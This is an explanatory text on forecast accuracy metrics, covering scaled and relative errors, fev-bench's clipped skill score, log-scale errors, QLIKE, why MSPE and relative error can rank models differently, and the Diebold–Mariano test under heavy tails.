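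Davydenko and Fildes make the same objection to MASE, arguing that its ordinary mean favours the benchmark. The objection applies when the denominator is the benchmark's error in the test period, since the benchmark then always scores 1. If the denominator comes from past data, the analyst can calculate a MASE for the benchmark too, and comparing the two scores does not favour the benchmark in this way.

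On their consumer-goods data, the forecasts that staff had adjusted were 9 points worse than the unadjusted ones by MAPE, but better by most of the substitute scores.

| Score | Software's forecasts | Staff's adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled error, averaged over products | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same, with 5% trimming | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

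Much of the disagreement between the two scores comes from upward adjustments, which raised the MAPE from 39% to 62% but lowered the average relative MAE by 4%. The staff's worst upward adjustments tended to occur when demand was low, which is when dividing by the actual value inflates an error most.

The score never divides by actual values, so zeros among them cause no problem. It fails when either model's MAE on a series is zero, and it becomes unstable when one is close to zero. With several forecasts per series, it roughly favors forecasts of the median, because each ratio compares average absolute errors. If each series has only one forecast, the score becomes a geometric mean of single-error ratios, which favors a model whose forecasts are occasionally almost exact.

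Suppose a model's errors are 20% larger than the benchmark's in ten periods, but in an eleventh its error is a thousandth of the benchmark's. The geometric mean of the eleven ratios is 0.63, so the model seems 37% better. Davydenko and Fildes compare two models whose errors have the same variance. One model's errors follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the other's are normal. The geometric mean of the ratios is about 0.69, which favours the first model, because it has more very small errors to offset its very large ones.

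Chen and colleagues limit each period's influence by replacing the ratio with |e| / (|e| + |e*|), where e is the model's error and e* the benchmark's. The result is between 0 and 1, and they set it to 0.5 if both errors are zero. They average these values and convert the average back into a ratio. In the eleven-period example, this gives 0.98 instead of 0.63, which is more sensible but still puts the model slightly ahead. The score also has no simple target.

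### How fev-bench combines its tasks

The same problem arises when forecasting benchmarks combine results from many datasets. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) describe *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks, such as forecasting energy demand or retail sales. For each task, they divide the model's error, such as its MASE, by that of a seasonal naive forecast. They then clip the ratios, raising any below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering any above 100 to 100. Finally, they subtract the geometric mean of the ratios from 1 to get a skill score. A skill score of 0.3 means the model's errors are on average 30% smaller than those of the seasonal naive forecast.

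Clipping keeps one extreme ratio from dominating the score, but it also hides how bad a failure was, which matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. Suppose a model matches the baseline on 99 tasks and has a million times the baseline's error on the hundredth. Without clipping, its skill score would be −15%. With clipping it is −4.7%, the same as if that error had been only a hundred times the baseline's.

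Clipping can also make the ranking of models depend on the baseline, as Shchur and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose model A has errors of 1,000 and 1 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 200 and 4. If the baseline's errors are 1 and 1, clipping reduces both models' first ratio to 100, and A does better, with a geometric mean of 10 against B's 20. If the baseline's errors are 10 and 1, no ratio exceeds 100, so clipping has no effect, and B does better, with 8.9 against A's 10.

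The treatment of failed runs has a larger effect on incentives. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the baseline's error, so its ratio is 1. A model that crashes scores better on that task than one that finishes with twice the baseline's error. Readers can guard against both problems by asking for the number of clipped ratios and failed runs beside each skill score.

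Clipping happens only after the errors in each task are averaged, so it can't repair a task that contains a series like the Danish one. Shchur and colleagues checked their tasks for past errors close to zero and found no such problem.

### Errors on the log scale

Tofallis proposes replacing relative error with the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. Squaring and averaging gives

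mean squared log error = (1/n) Σ (log(xₜ/yₜ))²

The squared logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value is the same for forecasts of half and double the actual value, and changing the unit has no effect. Tofallis proves that a model fitted by least squares on the logarithmic scale predicts the geometric mean, which is also the score's target. For the shopkeeper, the geometric mean is 10^0.3 × 20^0.4 × 60^0.3, or about 22.6. Taking the absolute value of the logarithm instead of squaring it makes the target the median, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the outcomes.

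Squared log error rises much more slowly than relative error as the actual value approaches zero. If actual values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared log error is finite, unlike the expected relative error, and the best constant forecast is about 0.37. An analyst can therefore use squared log error on positive data that sometimes come close to zero.

Forecasts under log scores are unbiased only on the log scale, although Hewamalage and colleagues describe them as unbiased. The target is the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary mean unless the outcome is certain. For the lognormal distribution with s = 0.5, the target is 100 when the mean is 113, so forecasts that do well on this score will usually add up to less than the actual total.

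An exact zero still makes the score infinite, and negative values have no logarithm. The usual fix is to add 1 to both numbers and use log((x + 1)/(y + 1)). The square root of the mean squared value is called the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), which several retail forecasting competitions have used. For the shop, A's RMSLE is 0.57 and B's is 0.29. Nearly all of A's score comes from its forecast of 2 in week 3.

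| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric MAPE, with 0/0 counted as zero | 63% | 26% | B |
| Pooled percentage error | 25% | 33% | A |
| RMSSE | 0.37 | 0.65 | A |
| RMSLE, with sales in units | 0.57 | 0.29 | B |

Adding 1 makes the score depend on the unit. If the shop records its sales in packs of ten, week 1's sales become 1.2 and A's forecast for week 3 becomes 0.2. The RMSLEs are then 0.11 for A and 0.15 for B, so A does better. The added 1 now represents ten units instead of one, and it shrinks differences between values much smaller than 1.

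### QLIKE

Researchers who forecast the volatility of financial returns often use the scale-free score for the mean that Gneiting lists. They call it QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood:

QLIKE = y/x − log(y/x) − 1

It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive otherwise. To see why its target is the mean, replace y by its mean m wherever it appears outside a logarithm. Apart from terms that do not involve the forecast, the expected score is

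m/x + log x

This falls until x reaches m and then rises, so the best forecast is the mean. The shopkeeper should forecast 29, the same as under squared error.

QLIKE penalizes low forecasts more than high ones. It gives 6.7 for a forecast of a tenth of the actual value and 1.4 for a forecast of ten times the actual value. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) notes that QLIKE is far more sensitive than squared error to very low forecasts and less sensitive to very high ones. This asymmetry doesn't bias the best forecast away from the mean. When outcomes have a long upper tail, it raises the best forecast from the median to the mean.

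The score itself goes to infinity as the actual value approaches zero, but only through the term −log y, which is the same for every model. The loss difference between forecasts x₁ and x₂ does not contain it:

y/x₁ − y/x₂ + log(x₁/x₂)

As the actual value y goes to zero, the difference between the QLIKE scores of forecasts x₁ and x₂ approaches log(x₁/x₂), which is finite. For forecasts of 3 and 4 and an actual value of 0.01, the relative errors differ by 10,000 percentage points, while the QLIKE scores differ by only 0.29. If some actual values are exactly zero, the analyst can drop the −log y term and use y/x + log x, which gives the same differences between forecasts.

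Published averages from the two versions of QLIKE are not comparable. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), a study of stock volatility, stores both and warns against interchanging their means and percentages. To interpret a "10% lower QLIKE", the reader needs to know which version the author used.

The loss difference is also a straight-line function of y, which matters in finance because nobody can observe volatility directly. Researchers use a noisy substitute, such as the squared daily return. If the substitute is right on average given what is known beforehand, the expected loss difference is the same as with the true value, so noise does not change which model has the better expected score. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007) derives the general conditions for this. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021)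 restates a later result of Patton's that squared error is the only score with this property that depends solely on the difference between forecast and actual value, and QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio. The two can still disagree, and *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) shows that scores with this property can even give completely contradictory rankings.

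QLIKE divides by the forecast, so it fails when the forecast is close to zero. A forecast of 0.001 for an actual value of 1 scores 992. If the actual value is zero, lowering the forecast towards zero improves y/x + log x without limit. Model B's forecast of 0 for the shop's third week has no usable score in either version. Replacing that forecast with 0.1 would give a very different result from replacing it with 0.001.

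*Information Flow and Market Risk* raises any forecast below 0.000001 to that value and records each time this happens. The floor avoids division by zero, but the score can still be very large. The study applies QLIKE to squared volatilities, so a forecast at the floor with an actual volatility of 0.2 would score about 40 billion. Still, a modeller can prevent forecasts near zero, for example by using a model that always predicts a sensible positive value, but has no control over how small the actual values are.

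Gneiting also describes a family of scores by Patton that are all consistent for the mean and include both QLIKE and squared error. One of them is

y log(y/x) − y + x

When the actual value is zero, the first term is zero and the score is x. The score therefore works for counts with some zeros, as long as the forecasts are positive. It also meets the toy shop's need, because a 5% miss in a Christmas week counts ten times as much as a 5% miss in an ordinary week. But the score is not scale-free, so it suits a single series or several in the same unit.

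### Scores for different kinds of data

The table separates scores by target, because a score that handles zeros well can still reward the wrong forecast.

| Data | If the user needs the mean | If the user needs the median | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One series, all values far above zero | MSPE, or QLIKE if equal percentage misses should count equally | Absolute error or absolute log error | Whether a few high values dominate MSPE |
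| One series with some zeros or very small values | MSPE, or y log(y/x) − y + x | Absolute error or pooled percentage error | Forecasts must be positive for the second score |
| More than half the values are zero | MSPE, or RMSSE with many forecasts per series | Absolute error, but the best forecast is usually zero | Whether a forecast of zero is any use |
| Some negative values | MSPE or scaled squared error | Absolute error or MASE | Log scores and QLIKE do not work |
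| Several series in different units | Scaled squared error | MASE | Past data that hardly vary |
| Several series whose level has changed since the past data | Geometric mean of MSPE ratios | Average relative MAE | Ratios near zero, and at least five forecasts per series |
| Several series of positive values with little past data | QLIKE | Absolute log error | Forecasts near zero for QLIKE, exact zeros for log error |

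## Why the two scores can rank the same models differently

In any single period, MSPE and MRPE prefer the same model, because both give the better score to the smaller miss. They can disagree about a whole test because they give the periods different weights. Write a and b for the sizes of model A's and model B's misses in one period. The loss difference, A's score minus B's, is then

squared error: a² − b² = (a − b) × (a + b)

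relative error: a/|y| − b/|y| = (a − b) × 1/|y|

Both formulas contain the gap between the misses, a − b. Squared error multiplies this gap by the sum of the misses, so periods with large misses count more. Relative error divides it by the actual value, so periods with small actual values count more. The two scores can rank the models differently only if each model is closer in some periods, since a model that is closer in every period does better on both.

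In the four-period example, A is closer in the first three periods and B in the last.

| Period | Actual value | A's miss | B's miss | Squared-error difference | Relative-error difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 12 | −128 | −8 points |
| 2 | 80 | 3 | 8 | −55 | −6 points |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 3 | −5 | −5 points |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | +9 | +250 points |
| Mean | | 3.0 | 5.9 | −45 | +58 points |

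Dividing the errors, rather than squaring them, reverses the ranking. Without division, A scores better whether the errors are squared (MSPE) or not (average absolute error, 3.0 against 5.9). With division, B scores better whether the errors are squared (squared relative error, 0.07 against 2.25) or not (MRPE).

Squaring can also reverse a ranking. Suppose every actual value is 100, one model misses by 1, 1, 1 and 9, and another misses by 4 every time. The first model has the lower MRPE, 3% against 4%, but the higher MSPE, 21 against 16. Dividing every miss by 100 can't change the order, so the squaring must cause the reversal. Average absolute error, which doesn't square the misses, is 3 against 4 and ranks the models the same way as MRPE.

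### Targets, weights and luck

The models may have done well in different periods because their forecasts are different features of the same predictive distribution, because they have different strengths, or because one of them was lucky in a few periods that count heavily in the score. The arithmetic of the scores cannot determine which explanation is correct.

The shopkeeper who expects sales of 10, 20 or 60 gets the best MSPE by forecasting 29 and the best MRPE by forecasting 10. The two scores can therefore rank two models in opposite orders even when both models use the exact distribution, and a longer test makes the reversal more certain. In simulations of data whose scatter grows with their level, Tofallis found that log-scale errors were far better than MAPE for selecting models.

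The two scores can rank models differently even if neither model is biased, because the models may have different strengths. Suppose one model of the toy shop's sales misses by 5% every week, both in the 48 ordinary weeks of 100 units and in the four Christmas weeks of 1,000. Another misses by 10% in ordinary weeks and 3% in Christmas weeks, and both are too high as often as too low. The second model has the lower MSPE, 162 against 215, but the higher MRPE, 9.5% against 5%. The rankings will differ every year, because the first model is better in ordinary weeks and the second is better in Christmas weeks. The shop could use the first for most of the year and the second in December.

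Chance can make the two scores rank equally good models differently. Suppose two models have independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread, and the actual values hardly vary, so that MRPE is nearly proportional to average absolute error. Over a long test, the difference between the models' MSPEs has a correlation of 0.94 with the difference between their MRPEs. The scores rank the models differently when these differences have opposite signs, which happens about 11% of the time for two normal quantities with that correlation. If the errors instead follow Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the correlation drops to 0.77 and the scores disagree 22% of the time. They disagree more often when the actual values vary. When one model is truly better on both scores, a long enough test removes these disagreements.

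### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting simulated a volatile daily asset value for which there is no doubt about who forecasts best. Each day's value y is the square of a normal random number with mean zero and variance σ². The variance changes from day to day:

σ²ₜ = 0.20 yₜ₋₁ + 0.75 σ²ₜ₋₁ + 0.05

A large value today makes a large value tomorrow more likely. Given everything known today, the next value has mean σ²ₜ, which averages 1 over the long run.

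Three forecasters each make 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. The statistician knows σ²ₜ and reports it every day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. The last row of the table is for a forecaster who also knows σ²ₜ and reports the best forecast for each score.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
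| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best forecast for each score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician has the best score only on squared error. The table gives relative errors as multiples of the actual value. Converted to a percentage, her MRPE is 25.8 million percent, about 18 times the pessimist's.

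These relative errors mostly measure the size of the forecasts. When the actual value y is tiny, the relative error of a forecast x is close to x/y, and these periods contribute nearly all of the average. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and his MRPE is also 100 times as large. The statistician's forecasts average about 20 times the pessimist's, and his MRPE is about 18 times as large.

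Tiny values are common here because the chance of a value below t is proportional to the square root of t when t is small. The smallest of 100,000 values is typically around one ten-billionth, and that single day adds several hundred thousand to the optimist's MRPE. With ten times as many forecasts, the MRPE would typically be about ten times as high.

A forecaster who ignores the data and predicts 0.0000000001 every day beats all three on relative error, with a score of 1.00.

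The pessimist also narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median in this simulation is 0.455σ²ₜ, but the statistician reports the mean. If she multiplied every forecast by 0.455, her score would improve from 0.97 to 0.86, compared with the pessimist's 0.96. On the error divided by the forecast, if she multiplied by 2.366 instead, she would score 0.75 and beat the optimist.

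Squared error ranks the forecasters correctly, but even 100,000 forecasts are too few to estimate its long-run value accurately. Given σ²ₜ, the next value has a variance of 2σ⁴ₜ, so the statistician's long-run MSPE is twice the average of σ⁴ₜ. The equation for σ²ₜ implies that this average is 5.57, which makes the long-run MSPE 11.1, more than twice the 5.07 in the table. Rare bursts of extreme volatility account for much of the long-run average, and Gneiting's run apparently contained few of them.

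This series is an extreme case because its most likely values are those closest to zero. The simulation shows that relative error can rank a constant forecast above the true mean, but we would need other evidence to know how often rankings change on ordinary data.

### How often rankings change in practice

Average rankings over many series usually change little. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found the smallest discrepancies between measures in the same category, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors. Replacing MSPE with MRPE is a bigger change than replacing one percentage error with another, so it may change the rankings more. Koning, Franses and Hibon found a significant relationship among the accuracy measures in the M3 competition, but this only shows that the measures are not unrelated. However, *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble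 Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) lists as one finding of the original M-Competition that the choice of measure can change the ranking of the methods.

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, measured the agreement between squared and absolute error. Their benchmark has 1,290 series of traffic to applications run by the payment company Alipay. They tested ten models in 18 configurations, which varied the horizon (48, 288 or 512 steps), the amount of past data, and whether related series were forecast jointly or separately.

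The overall rankings by squared and absolute error had a rank correlation of 0.73, which for ten models corresponds to a typical shift of about two places. Within single configurations, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 and averaged 0.85. For single series, Kendall's correlation was 0.72. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the two scores agreed on about 86% of pairs.

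Two of the ten models that Xue and colleagues compare are simple baselines with about twice the absolute error of the others. If both scores always rank these two below the other eight, they order roughly a fifth of the pairs among those eight differently, although Xue and colleagues call their metrics remarkably consistent. Neither score divides by the actual value, so the disagreement comes only from squaring.

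#### The TimesFM-3 simulation

*Foundation or Formula?* compares TimesFM-3 with five classical methods at a horizon of 12 steps and appears to show a clear reversal between MAPE and MASE. On one seasonal process, the seasonal naive forecast ranks first by MAPE, with 2.36%, and automatic ARIMA, a classical method that chooses its own settings, ranks third, with 2.86%. By MASE, automatic ARIMA ranks first for every series length except the shortest. *Foundation or Formula?* attributes the change to MAPE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts.

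A simpler explanation is that the two rankings cover different sets of series. The paper gives one MAPE for each process, apparently averaged over all four series lengths, but a separate MASE for each length. Automatic ARIMA did badly on the shortest series, with a MASE of 2.28 against 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast. Averaging MASE over all four lengths gives 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast, 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.27 for automatic ARIMA. This average puts all six methods in the same order as MAPE does.

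The same calculation can be done for the other seven processes with a defined MAPE. The six methods rank in the same order on both scores for five of these processes, and two methods swap places in each of the other two. One swap changes which method ranks first, but the top three methods for that process are within 2% of each other on both scores. Most of these simulated series fluctuate around 100 with modest errors, and under those conditions MRPE and absolute error should nearly agree.

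The ninth process imitates a slow-selling product, with zeros in about 70% of periods. MAPE is undefined for all 800 of its series, so any comparison by MAPE leaves out the process on which the scores disagree most. With 200 past values, TimesFM-3 has a MASE of 0.69, while the five classical methods all score at least 0.93. Its RMSSE is 0.80, which is worse than four of the five. Symmetric MAPE ranks a third method first, the naive forecast, which is often exactly zero when the actual value is zero.

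MASE and RMSSE disagree mostly because the best forecast under MASE is the median, while under RMSSE it is the mean. TimesFM-3 reports the median of its predictive distribution, which is close to zero for this process, and a constant forecast of zero does even better on MASE. The model also supplies nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Reporting the average of these instead, with the model and its predictive distribution unchanged, improved its RMSSE from 0.77–0.81, depending on series length, to 0.69–0.76, level with the best methods. Its MASE worsened from 0.68–0.78 to 0.92–1.00.

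#### Sunspots, one step ahead

de Carvalho, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting*, forecast seven series one step ahead. For each series they compared the best single neural network, the best pair of networks in which one predicts the other's errors, and the best pair in which a network predicts the errors of a quantum-circuit model. On six of the seven series, squared error, absolute error and MAPE all put the three systems in the same order. The exception was the yearly number of sunspots, which they had rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

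| System | MSPE | Average absolute error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0105 | 0.0885 | 111% |
| Two networks | 0.0044 | 0.0650 | 62% |
| Quantum model and network | 0.0109 | 0.0768 | 59% |

The quantum system is the worst of the three on MSPE and the best on MAPE. De Carvalho and colleagues explain that it predicted the lowest values better, and relative error gives those the most weight. They also note that the two-network system follows the overall shape of the series better.

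The test set contains only about 38 years, so a few misses could decide either ranking. A single miss of half the rescaled range would add 0.0066 to a model's MSPE, about as much as the gap between the quantum system and the two networks. A miss of 0.12 would add as much as the gap between the quantum system and the single network. The 3-point lead on MAPE over the two networks could also come from a single year, because a miss of 0.05 in a year with an actual value of 0.04 adds more than 3 points.

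#### The choice of what to forecast

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, scored 25 methods on forecasts of the next six months of monthly spending by 1,887 business customers of a marketplace. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all customers together, came first on RMSSE, while the pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 came first on MASE. The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 calculated from the published averages. The four best methods on MASE are within 1% of each other, so the difference in first place does not mean much.

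The weight given to each customer also changed the ranking. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had a lower mean RMSSE than the marketplace's existing method (0.91 against 1.09). But when Islam and Mohammed pooled the absolute errors of all customers, LightGBM did significantly worse, presumably because the largest customers dominate the pooled errors.

Changing the forecasting task affected the existing method's rank more than changing the score did. The method ranked second of 19 at forecasting the marketplace's total, but 23rd of 25 at forecasting each customer. Ranking the forecasts of the total by RMSSE instead of pooled percentage error only moved it from second to first. An analyst whose models rank differently under two scores should therefore check that both rankings cover the same series, horizons and level of detail before attributing the difference to the scores.

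#### Longer horizons

Of these studies on real or benchmark data, only the sunspot comparison is limited to one-step-ahead forecasts. Studies with longer horizons probably overstate how often different targets reverse a one-step ranking, because predictive distributions widen with the horizon. Suppose the logarithm of a series moves each month by an independent normal amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The relative-error target is then 1.5% below the mean one month ahead and 16% below it twelve months ahead. A model that forecasts the mean therefore has an expected MRPE very close to the minimum at one month but well above it at twelve.

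The horizon does not always matter this much. When Islam and Mohammed extended their horizon from six months to twelve, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one. That supports using a six-month ranking for twelve-month forecasts, but it does not show whether either ranking would hold one month ahead.

### Why averages agree when single series do not

Suppose a retailer compares two models, A and B, on 1,000 products. A has the lower squared error on 600 products and B on the other 400. Switching to relative error changes the winner on 150 products, with 90 going from A to B and 60 from B to A. A still wins on 570 products, and its average rank moves only from 1.40 to 1.43. The retailer would choose A under either score if it wanted one model for everything, but it would change its choice for 150 products if it chose a model for each.

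Averaging tends to cancel reversals due to luck, because they go in both directions, but it often does not cancel reversals due to the scores' different targets. If B forecasts lower than A, switching from squared to relative error will change the better model from A to B on many skewed products and from B to A on few, and the average ranking will change as well. In Xue and colleagues' benchmark, the two overall rankings agreed less than the two rankings within a typical configuration did, so combining more results does not guarantee more agreement.

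*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) argues that the purpose of a ranking is to predict which methods will do well in similar applications. It calls a ranking stable if repeating the comparison in similar circumstances gives a similar order. By this standard, a reversal between the two scores is a reason to prefer another method elsewhere if it appears in most slow-selling products, but not if five unusual products cause it.

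### Models trained on different scores

Models trained on different scores may estimate different targets, even if the analyst didn't intend it. Hewamalage and colleagues consider it unfair to compare models by absolute error if only one was trained on absolute error and the others on squared error.

Older experiments suggest the training score makes little difference. Makridakis (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, fitted three exponential smoothing methods to the 1,001 series of the M-Competition with several loss functions, some of which penalized high and low forecasts unequally. In the great majority of cases, the choice of loss function did not affect accuracy on later data. This supports the doubts in *Forecasting and loss functions* about matching the training and evaluation scores.

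The result may not hold for neural networks. On a series without a trend, simple exponential smoothing forecasts close to the mean on average, whichever score it was trained on. A network has no such restriction and can learn to forecast the median if trained on absolute error, or a much lower value if trained on relative error. Anyone comparing a smoothing method with a network should therefore report which score each was trained on.

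### Finding the cause of a reversal

When MSPE and MRPE rank models A and B differently, the analyst can start by subtracting B's loss from A's in each period and plotting the running total for each score. A steady slope means that one model is better throughout the test. A sudden jump means that one period has a large effect on the total, and a slope that changes direction with the season suggests that the models have different strengths. In the four-period example, the running total for squared error is −128, −183, −188 and −179. For relative error it is −8, −14, −19 and +231 percentage points, so the last period alone reverses the ranking by relative error.

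de Carvalho and colleagues used a similar plot for the sunspots, with a separate line for each system's accumulated error. The quantum system had the lowest total squared error until the last trough in the series, where its errors became large enough to put it in last place. Its MSPE ranking therefore depends on one stretch of the test. Under MAPE, the totals of all three systems rose sharply only in the troughs.

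#### Removing influential periods

Next, the analyst can count how many periods she must remove to change which model leads. She removes the period that contributes most to the leading model's advantage, recalculates both models' scores without it, and repeats until the other model leads. She should choose periods by the difference between the two models' losses, not by the size of their errors, because a period in which both models miss badly by the same amount does not affect the ranking.

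Removing enough periods eliminates any lead, so the number of removals needs a benchmark. If the loss differences are roughly normal and the lead in a 50-period test is twice its standard error, reversing it takes about eight removals. If one or two are enough, the ranking depends on a few extreme periods, and a longer test would be more useful than further analysis. In the four-period example, removing period 4 puts A ahead on MRPE, while B takes the lead on MSPE only after periods 1 and 2 are both removed.

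#### Comparing high and low periods

A forecaster can check whether the models have different strengths by comparing them separately in periods when the series is high and when it is low. She should sort the periods by something known in advance, such as the previous value or the time of year. Sorting by the actual value would confuse a model's strengths with its tendency to forecast high or low. A model that always forecasts low will look good in the periods that turned out low, even if it has no special ability to recognize them.

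If model A is better on both scores in the high periods and model B is better on both in the low ones, the overall rankings differ because the scores weight the periods differently. This happens in the toy shop example, where one model is better in ordinary weeks and the other before Christmas. If the scores still disagree within each group, the cause is more likely to be a difference in targets or a few extreme periods.

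#### Rescaling the forecasts

To test for different targets, the analyst adjusts each model's forecasts to suit each score. She needs a set of earlier one-step-ahead forecasts that neither the training data nor the test set includes. On these, she finds the factor c that gives the lowest score when she multiplies all of a model's forecasts by it. For squared error, the factor is

c = Σ xₜyₜ / Σ xₜ²

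When the forecasts xₜ and actual values yₜ are positive, each term of the relative error is |yₜ − cxₜ|/yₜ, which equals xₜ/yₜ times |yₜ/xₜ − c|. The best c is therefore a weighted median of the ratios yₜ/xₜ, with weights xₜ/yₜ. When the ratios are sorted from smallest to largest, this median is the ratio at which the running total of the weights first reaches half their sum.

Suppose the shopkeeper sold 10 units a month in three earlier months, 20 in four others and 60 in another three. One model always forecast 29 and another always forecast 10. We multiply each model's forecasts by the factor that minimizes its score over those ten months. For squared error, the factors are 1 and 2.9, so both models forecast 29 after rescaling. For relative error, the factors are about 0.345 and 1, so both forecast 10. The models then tie on both scores, which shows that the scores ranked them differently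 only because the models' forecasts were set for different targets.

With real models, the analyst applies the factors to the test forecasts and scores them again, using the squared-error factors for MSPE and the relative-error factors for MRPE. If the same model now has the lower error on both scores, it uses the available information better, and the original reversal came mostly from the targets. If the rankings still differ, extreme periods or differences in the models' strengths could still explain why. If the best factor for relative error is close to zero, as it would be in Gneiting's simulation, the analyst should stop using relative error for that series.

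Multiplying every forecast by a single factor corrects them only if they are all too high or too low by the same proportion. If uncertainty varies from period to period, the right factor varies too. When a model supplies a predictive distribution, the analyst can instead calculate the target of each score separately for every period. The TimesFM-3 researchers did this approximately when they averaged the quantiles. The analyst can also use a Murphy diagram, a graph that compares models across a family of scores with the same target, to check whether the models' ranking depends on which of those scores she uses.

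## Testing whether a difference in score is more than chance

Suppose one set of inflation forecasts has an MSPE of 1.80 and another has 1.92. Diebold (2012) uses this example in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* to point out that one set will come out ahead in any test period, even if both are equally good in the long run. The test he published with Roberto Mariano in 1995 checks whether a lead could easily be luck. It works with any score that gives a number for each period, including squared error and relative error.

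### The Diebold–Mariano test

For one-step-ahead forecasts, the analyst takes four steps:

1. In each period, subtract model B's loss from model A's.
2. Average these loss differences.
3. Estimate the standard error of the average.
4. Divide the average by its standard error.

If the two models have the same expected score, the ratio of the mean loss difference to its standard error is approximately standard normal in a long test, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Analysts usually call a difference significant when the ratio is outside that range. Suppose 50 loss differences have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If they are independent, the standard error is 1.5/√50 = 0.212 and the ratio is 1.89, so Model B's lead is not quite significant.

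Step 3 is harder when loss differences in neighboring periods are related. Write γ₀ for their variance and γⱼ for the covariance between differences j periods apart. A common estimate is

(standard error)² = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(q + 1)) γⱼ]

where the sum runs from j = 1 to q. One rule sets q to the whole part of 4(n/100)^(2/9), which is 3 for 50 forecasts. If neighboring differences have a correlation of 0.3 and more distant ones have none, the standard error rises by 20% and the ratio falls from 1.89 to 1.57.

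*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) repeats Diebold and Mariano's observation that the errors of ideal k-step-ahead forecasts are dependent over at most k − 1 periods. Ideal one-step-ahead forecasts would therefore need no correction for dependence. Real forecasts are seldom ideal, and large errors often come in clusters, so it is safer to make the correction.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that the 1.96 cut-off can be inaccurate in small samples. A common remedy is to take the cut-off from Student's t distribution, which raises it to 2.01 for 50 forecasts.

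The test assumes that the loss difference has a constant mean, a positive and finite variance, and covariances that depend only on how far apart the periods are. The errors need not be normal, and each model's losses need not be stable. For example, a crisis that adds the same amount to both models' losses does not change the difference. Diebold recommends plotting the loss differences to look for trends and breaks, since these would mean that one model was improving relative to the other.

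One model may still be better than the other when the ratio is inside ±1.96. If the difference in score has a true mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the chance of a significant result in favor of B is only 47% with 50 independent periods and reaches 80% with about 110.

### One extreme period

Adding a 51st period with a loss difference of −10 to the example lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.20, raises the standard error from 0.21 to 0.29, and reduces the ratio from 1.89 to 0.67.

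An extreme period in B's favor does not help B much either. A difference of +10 raises the ratio only to 2.10, and a difference of +100 lowers it to 1.20. As one difference grows in size, the ratio approaches 1 or −1, because that period makes up nearly all of both the average and its standard error.

### Why relative error can break the test

Relative error produces such periods whenever the actual value is close to zero. For a tiny y, the loss difference between forecasts x₁ and x₂ is about

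(|x₁| − |x₂|)/|y|

Under relative error, the square of the loss difference contains 1/y². Unless the two forecasts converge when y is small, the loss difference has a finite variance only if E[1/Y²] is finite. For a positive series, this requires a > 2, where a is the power that describes how fast small values become rare.

If the variance is infinite, the test can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose a series equals 4 in 99% of periods and 0.04 in the other 1%. Model A always forecasts 3 and model B always forecasts 2. A's relative error is usually 25% and B's is 50%, but in the rare periods A's is 7,400% and B's is 4,900%. Over the long run B is slightly better, with an MRPE of 98.5% against A's 98.75%.

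There is a 60% chance that the value 0.04 never occurs in 50 periods. A then leads by 25 percentage points in every period, so the standard error is zero and the ratio is infinite in A's favor. If 0.04 occurs once, the ratio is about 0.5 in B's favor, which is far from significant. This series has a finite variance, but 50 periods are too few to estimate it reliably.

*Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls a significant result in the wrong direction a type III error. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a similar result for range forecasts, where the rare event is an actual value outside the range. If the test period is too short to expect even one such event, the Diebold–Mariano test almost always finds a significant difference, although no valid test could determine which forecast is better.

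Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, measured how often the test gives the wrong result when the variance is infinite. They simulated loss differences with a true mean of zero, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference 5% of the time. Of the extreme differences, 90% had the same sign. The tail index in the table describes how quickly extreme differences become rare. For relative error, it generally equals a.

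| Tail index | Diebold–Mariano, 1,000 periods | Diebold–Mariano, 100,000 periods | Subsampling, 1,000 periods | Subsampling, 100,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
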